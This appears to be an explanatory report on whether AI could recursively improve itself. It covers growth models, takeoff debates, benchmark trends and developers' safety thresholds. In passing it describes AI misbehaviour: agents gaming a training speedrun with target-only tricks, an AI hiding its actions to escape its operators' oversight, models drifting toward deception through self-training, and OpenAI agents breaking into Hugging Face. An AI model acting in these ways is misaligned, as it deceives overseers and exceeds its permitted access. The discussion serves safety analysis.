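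The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. A different but constant ratio would not affect their estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could make both wrong. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Wages for many of the years were also estimates, based on sources such as job advertisements.

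### Improvements that need larger models

A fixed supply of chips could hold back progress in another way, because some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then estimated how much each innovation would save in a large training run. Their estimates account for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

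The smaller factor is about 9% a year. If software improved only that fast while research staff grew at its recent rate, r would be about 0.1. This is an extreme case, because companies could keep finding improvements that work at the large scale they have already reached. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing, which would also halve r.

This differs from the constant 50% delay, which leaves software less advanced on any given date. With that delay, software still doubles just as many times in the long run for each doubling of research effort. But if software would have improved only half as fast in the past without larger training runs, each doubling of research effort by itself produced only half as many software doublings. Halving the estimates in the table would put every central value below 1, with the highest falling from 1.89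 to about 0.95. Forethought accepts that this problem "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training computation and capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 200 has no effect until the company can afford a larger training run.

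They also suggest that history might mislead here, because companies expected to keep buying more chips, which gave their researchers good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If companies could no longer add chips, researchers could look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Training computation grew throughout the period studied, so the record doesn't show how well this would work.

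### Better data counted as better algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include the effects of better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Forethought also thinks better data may explain a large fraction of the measured gains.

If so, r depends on whether AI systems can keep improving the data. Suppose software has doubled 1.2 times for each doubling of research effort, and half of that came from better data. If AI systems can improve data as productively as people did, r stays at 1.2. If they get only half as much from the same growth in effort, data contribute 0.3 instead of 0.6, and r falls to 0.9. If improvements to data stop, r falls to 0.6. In this example, progress accelerates only if better data contribute more than two thirds as much as before.

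Cunningham and colleagues expect the answer to depend on the kind of data. Filtering the text for pretraining seems to give a one-time gain, because a company can remove bad text only once. Tasks and examples for later training are easier to keep producing, and AI systems can help design them. The self-training experiments support this view for programming and mathematics, but much less for other fields. On the other side of the dispute, Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress has helped models get more out of the data they have, so a shortage of data need not stop that progress.

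### How strong is the feedback now?

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research and that doubling A doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a better model adds to the work of a company that still employs people. They treat human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments as parts of a single quantity of research effort, R. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration then becomes the product of three terms:

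[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The expression in square brackets is the return to research, which corresponds to λ/β. The next term measures how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and the last measures how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If doubling A exactly doubled research effort, the product of the last two terms would be 1, and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

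They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rise by about 4.5 points when training computation doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With a return of 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to sustain an acceleration, so their threshold is growth in research effort of about 15% per point.

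Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate that the actual figure is around 9% on a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since coding agents appeared, and growth of 9% per point for 16 points gives a factor of four. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, so the feedback would be too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, and when people work faster, the rest of the research process doesn't speed up by the same amount. Both reasons suggest that the true average is below 9%.

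But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the gain over the last eight would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

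The threshold is just as uncertain. For pretraining at the largest scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Even the 9% average would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

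### Growth spurts and additional loops

Even if the condition holds today, it may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose training consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, but even eliminating its cost would cut the original total by only 50%. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could also improve the first process. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

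Cunningham and colleagues also consider loops that could strengthen the main one. Better methods for running models let a company get more AI research out of the same chips, and some of that research can improve those methods further. This second loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the main loop were slightly too weak to do so alone. The second loop seems weak at present. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of additional speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

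Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve their models further. This loop is slower than improving software, and it depends on construction and politics. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues found reasons why an acceleration might not last, but considered none of them decisive. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration in capability. Even a system that was good only at optimizing algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from less data, which would remove one of the obstacles.

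### More tasks or cheaper work

In the standard model, research effort is a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers could always replace a genius. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. The stricter formula Lambert borrowed from Amdahl allows only twofold and tenfold increases. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

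For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't do before. After excluding progress that came from more training computation, the returns to capability are 3.45, well above the required value of 1.

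Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing power has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff has grown by a factor of about 2.4, which gives returns of 1.07. At that estimate, slowing efficiency progress by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

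The model omits the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold. The model also treats better-than-human judgment about which research to pursue only as a more efficient way to do an existing task, although such judgment might let a company progress much faster with the experiments it can run.

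## Have gains been smooth or sudden so far?

AI could improve very quickly without improving suddenly. A program that got 2.3% faster every day would be about 1,000 times as fast after ten months, though no single day would stand out. A program that stayed the same for years and then became 30% faster overnight would have improved suddenly, but not by much. Growth models mostly address speed, but jumps matter too, because people would have no weaker version of a dangerous system to study first.

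Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* contains the best-known argument against sudden jumps. A weaker version of a powerful system is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first, and he thinks it would have almost as large an effect. For example, if it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it. Similarly, before any AI is great at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it. Christiano still expected the transition to take only a few years, with the world already changing rapidly before the most powerful systems arrived.

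He thought the best argument against his view was that chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but no technology. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so their example doesn't show that a mind slightly weaker than ours would be useless. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can.

### The missing ingredient

In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has precursors, but he denies that a precursor's effect is proportional to how close it is to the final design. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have far less than 95% of the effect, because the last idea can make all the others work together. AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky also thinks Christiano dismisses the comparison between chimpanzees and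 humans too easily. A fairly small genetic change produced humans, who can learn engineering, physics and much else, so at least one small change in design has produced many abilities at once.

He compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows without further help. A mediocre self-improver and a great one could be just as close in design. But a reactor only slightly above the threshold needs almost 700 generations of neutrons to double its output. Those generations pass quickly because each lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a large AI training run can take months. An AI loop would therefore need to be well past the threshold, or have very short rounds, for its gains to look sudden.

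Yudkowsky's argument about circumstances is harder to answer. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave, because its operators would probably catch it if it misbehaved, but an AI that could hide everything would not have that reason. A smooth improvement in its ability to hide could therefore lead to a sudden change in its behaviour.

Christiano's argument works best for abilities that companies can measure and sell, since they have every reason to build weaker versions early. It works less well for abilities that are useless until complete. We can't yet test either man's main prediction, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years, and Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth to continue until just before a catastrophe. The record so far can only show how AI abilities have developed before the changes the two men predicted.

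### A steady index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure because it covers many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. Progress sped up without a sudden jump. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

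Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first of these models came out in September 2024. Models without this training have gained only 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and its o3 scored 147 in April 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page on the model, which is a gain over Gemini 3 Pro at a rate of about 16 points a year.

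The website Globaia, which displays Epoch's data, lists a later record of 174. This probably only looks like an acceleration, because Epoch seems to have revised its scale since an earlier table. That table had GPT-4 at about 126, while Globaia has it at 122.

A straight line on this index can represent fast growth. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points, so a gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to multiplying computation by ten every year. A plot of that multiple instead of the index would show a steep curve from the same results.

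### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has grown even faster. According to Anthropic, its best models could manage software tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon used to double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, before a correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. Anthropic later estimated it at roughly four months.

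METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Runaway feedback would produce a hyperbola, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. Epoch AI nevertheless finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, so the record looks more like two exponentials, the later one steeper, than a continuous speed-up.

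METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level in spring 2026. Models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours might now get similar results, so a jump could fail to show up on METR's chart.

The earlier part of the chart also has weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 tasks dominated discussion of AI progress in 2025, and that companies could train models for these tasks, perhaps unintentionally, because the topics are public. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work.

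### Why a smooth trend can look abrupt on one test

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen suddenly. The test places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve every environment. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In July, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric ...*, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

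*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the lower score is comparable with the earlier ones, but changing the harness added 37 points, slightly more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

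Steady improvement can produce a leap like this if a task requires many correct steps in a row. The table shows how often a model would finish a 50-step task if any mistake ruined the attempt. The chance of a mistake at each step halves from one row to the next.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
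| 0.625% | 73% |

The model's reliability improves at a steady rate, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then passes 50% within three halvings of its error rate. By this simple calculation, a rise from 1.5% to 30.2% would need mistakes to fall from about 8% of steps to 2.4%, which is a large improvement but far smaller than the 20-fold rise in the score. In real environments, some mistakes don't cause failure, so these numbers aren't estimates for Opus 5.

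New tests make gains look more sudden than they are, because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. An index that averages many tests makes gains look smoother, because scores on one test climb steeply while scores on others are still near zero or already near the maximum. The index could therefore hide a real jump in a single ability. Nobody can say whether Opus 5 made such a jump, because ARC-AGI-3 had existed for only a few months and there was no earlier trend to compare the result with.

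For safety, a single test may be a better guide than the index. Breaking into a computer network also requires many successful steps, so a model could go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within a few releases, while its index score rose no faster than usual. This supports part of what Yudkowsky said, since the effects can be abrupt even when the underlying progress is smooth.

### How much AI research does AI do?

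Most of the figures on AI's role in AI research come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that Claude's share of its merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. According to the company's automation index, Claude had the lead in 26% of research and development work by August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

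Writing code is also easier to automate than deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make such decisions using 129 moments from real work sessions, picked because the researcher had taken an unhelpful turn. Each model read the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's proposals better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

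Claude agents have also carried out a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weak supervisor instead of correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

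OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

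OpenAI's researchers use coding agents more than before. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that the last increase began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures spending, so it gives little indication of what researchers got for the money.

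Anthropic made more recent claims in a November 2026 video meant to sell shares to prospective shareholders. According to Willison, co-founder Tom Brown says in it that moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that Mythos got it running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. If accurate, this is a large saving on difficult engineering work. Brown also predicts that Claude will find ways to save computing power by itself, at an increasing rate.

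### Agents against people on a training speedrun

The NanoGPT test by METR (2026) compares agents with people more directly. It is based on a public speedrun, in which contestants try to train the model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It estimated that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed roughly constant while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Ideas apparently did not get harder to find over that range, though METR doubts that this would last.

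METR then ran six AI models on the problem, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 and last up to five days. METR summarized each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300. People would have achieved a 1.5% gain for about $3,750, so a full $10,000 run was poor value. METR thinks its setup wasted money, because experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced a much larger speedup.

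The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from these two models. The rest included tricks that worked only for this target, such as ending training at the first check that happened to reach it. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the processors but described the agents' changes in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speedup is small regardless of this assumption.

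The 1.5% gain is far smaller than the 52-fold speedup that Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's own test, but the two results involved different models and different starting points. Anthropic notes that the size of a speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and the speedrun's contestants had already removed most of the obvious waste. AI agents may therefore be excellent at improving neglected code but add little to work that experts have refined for years, and AI companies have plenty of both.

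The speedrun tested agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much they help people. The Decoder adds that METR didn't include the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

### Has the rate kept climbing?

If AI assistance were already feeding back strongly into AI progress, the rate of progress should be rising. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the rate has not kept climbing, and he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index supports his view, having risen by 14 to 16 points a year for two years, while AI researchers went from getting occasional help with code to using agents that write most of it.

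AI assistance probably didn't cause the 2024 acceleration either. In a forum comment, Popst points out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have sped up researchers. Reinforcement learning is a likelier cause. Models trained this way learn from their own successful attempts, so 2024 is the best candidate for when self-made data changed the pace of the whole field. The pace then held steady at the new rate.

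The rate of progress might even fall. Popst suspects that progress sped up temporarily because companies were expanding compute-intensive methods from a very low base. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total supply of chips.

AI assistance could be making a difference even if progress is steady. A model's scores reflect research from months earlier, so the effect of the newest agents may not be visible yet. Agents could also be making up for the fact that discoveries are getting harder to find. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. He adds that one unusually good result might have come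 from an increase in training computation that companies can't sustain.

Growth in computing power makes all these trends hard to interpret. Globaia says computing power grows fivefold a year. If computing power for training grows that fast, and each doubling adds 4.5 points to Epoch's index, it alone would account for about 10 of the 14 to 16 points gained each year. That would leave 4 to 6 points for human ideas, AI assistance and better data, including data that models made themselves. But the same calculation gives 10 points a year for the period before April 2024, when the index rose by only 8 a year, so at least one of the figures must be wrong for those years. To isolate the effect of self-made data, a company would have to train matching models with and without it, and none of these trends comes from such a comparison.

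The timing makes the causes still harder to separate. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that companies would open enormous new data centres just as they began to rely on automated researchers. It says automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognizable event. It starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a leading company uses computing power about four times as efficiently each year, and considers how much automated researchers might add. If they raised the yearly gain from fourfold to eightfold, Epoch's index would rise by an extra 4.5 points a year, which should be easy to see. If they raised it only to 4.8-fold, the index would rise by an extra 1.2 points a year, less than the 2-point gap between the current estimates of 14 and 16.

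## Where developers draw the line, and whether it has been crossed

AI companies' own safety policies require them to judge now how much AI is speeding up AI research, even though researchers don't yet agree on the answer. During 2026, Anthropic came close enough to the threshold in its policy that informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed it.

### What the policies measure

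OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. As a sign of this, OpenAI would accept either a superhuman "research-scientist agent" or an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

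At High, OpenAI must strengthen the security around the model, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI relies partly on automated tests, and chooses in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a level. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the results and other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

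Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed more often. In March 2025 the company separated two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Version 3, from February 2026, describes the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, from April, clarifies that AI must double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, which is a higher bar because researchers can work twice as fast without doubling that rate.

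The older policy required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them if a model automated entry-level research. Version 3 relies on published safety goals and on Risk Reports that cover all the company's deployed models. Anthropic says it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

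OpenAI's framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite in August because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

### Would drift cross any of these lines?

A self-training loop could make a company's models slightly more deceptive in every round without crossing any of these thresholds, as long as research continued at its usual pace and AI didn't replace any researchers. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because it fears a different danger, a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

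A footnote in OpenAI's framework widens the gap. If a model hasn't reached High, a version fine-tuned from it ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. A weak model could therefore change a great deal over many rounds of fine-tuning without triggering a new assessment.

Other parts of the policies might still cover this problem. OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cybersecurity ability on a large scale internally. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) notes that OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI would therefore have to guard against a drifting model of that kind, but only because of the model's hacking ability.

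Anthropic assesses misalignment separately from research ability. In September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026). Evidence of a gradual drift in values could lead it to raise the estimate again without any increase in speed, but such drift would be much harder to notice than those incidents were.

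The best safeguard against slow drift may be one that applies whenever a company trains a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would cover slow loops as well as fast ones. However, the guidelines are preliminary, and a loop that only fine-tunes a model on its best answers, as STaR did, might not count as reinforcement learning.

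### Anthropic's twofold test

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level research. It admitted that confidently ruling out that ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3 of its policy.

On 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low for Mythos 5.1. It said that the model was still well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". It added that METR's external tests were consistent with this. The argument from trends is weaker than it sounds, because if AI has been speeding up research more and more, a model can be on trend and still take the company past a twofold acceleration.

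Anthropic's estimates then rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5-fold or more and the card for Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7-fold, both figures still below twofold.

METR then published the first detailed outside estimate, based on work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR's researchers data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,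 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties.

METR was sure that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that share. Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

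This changes the picture of steady progress from September's public scores. Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the pace had hardly changed. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could still argue this, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued in 2023 that self-training would improve gradually, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

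Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it and released the model on 9 November, four days after METR's report. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that, after METR's findings, Anthropic couldn't confidently deny such an acceleration.

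They may partly be answering different questions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate reflected a newer internal model, while Mythos 5.2 was a variant of an earlier one. He considers the two fairly close in ability. But if a company assesses each model at release, when its researchers are already using a better one, its findings will understate its current pace of research.

The answer also depends on which period's pace AI must double. If 80% of METR's acceleration came from AI, AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times that of 2024–2025, which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.4 times. But Anthropic's policy uses the slower pace of 2018–2024 as its baseline. Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. If Anthropic's pace was 15 points a year and became 1.9 times as fast, it increased by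 more than 13 points a year, and AI's 80% share of that increase would be about 11. That is more than the 8 points a year the whole field gained before April 2024, so the company would have crossed the line.

This second calculation is rough because METR used a different index and Epoch AI's early figures are uncertain. Even so, the evidence doesn't justify a confident "no". Anthropic seems to have been close to its threshold in October and may well have been past it.

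Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would report where it stood in relation to its policy.

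In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also announced limits on the models' help with frontier model development. These limits don't depend on measuring whether AI is speeding up research, but they did not stop it from doing so inside Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI defines its Critical level as recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it denies having reached that. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) quotes OpenAI's September statement that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". OpenAI has given one model, Astra, a Critical rating, but for hacking rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model it had placed at that level.

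The High level is closer to what OpenAI says it has built. OpenAI's "research intern" resembles the assistant in the definition of High. But people often have to step in on longer tasks, and a strong mid-career engineer would presumably need less help.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the company for judging self-improvement without outside evaluators. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside organisations helped test biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman", even though AI systems already surpass people at some narrow research tasks. OpenAI could therefore truthfully deny having a superhuman researcher for a long time. The essay recommends letting independent evaluators, who wouldn't profit from continued development, decide whether the line has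 been crossed.

### Is a fixed line useful?

Supporters of fixed lines argue that a company can more easily promise caution before it has a valuable new model than after. Astra is the best example so far. When OpenAI found in August that the model might be at the Critical level for hacking, it paused some of the work on it, paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The written threshold was only part of the reason, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But with the threshold in place, people could ask a specific question that the company had to answer.

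A company that stops alone may fall behind competitors that don't. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". Its framework also lets it reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more careful than the competitor. Governments could ease this pressure by applying the same line to every developer. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks them to make such a decision possible.

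One objection is that a line is arbitrary if progress is smooth, since nothing special happens when research becomes 2.0 times as fast instead of 1.9. The companies' lines also differ from the economists' threshold. AI could double the pace of research once and then add nothing more, which would cross Anthropic's line without starting an explosion. Or the feedback could become self-sustaining when research was only 1.3 times as fast as before.

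The measurements can also come too late. OpenAI's second sign of Critical ability requires a fivefold speedup that continues for several months. If confirming the speedup took three months, the company would by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The first sign, a superhuman research agent, should appear earlier, but the company would have to recognize it, and developers can badly underestimate their models. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

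People who agree on a line can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune also reports a suggestion that the threshold might require a more severe security flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

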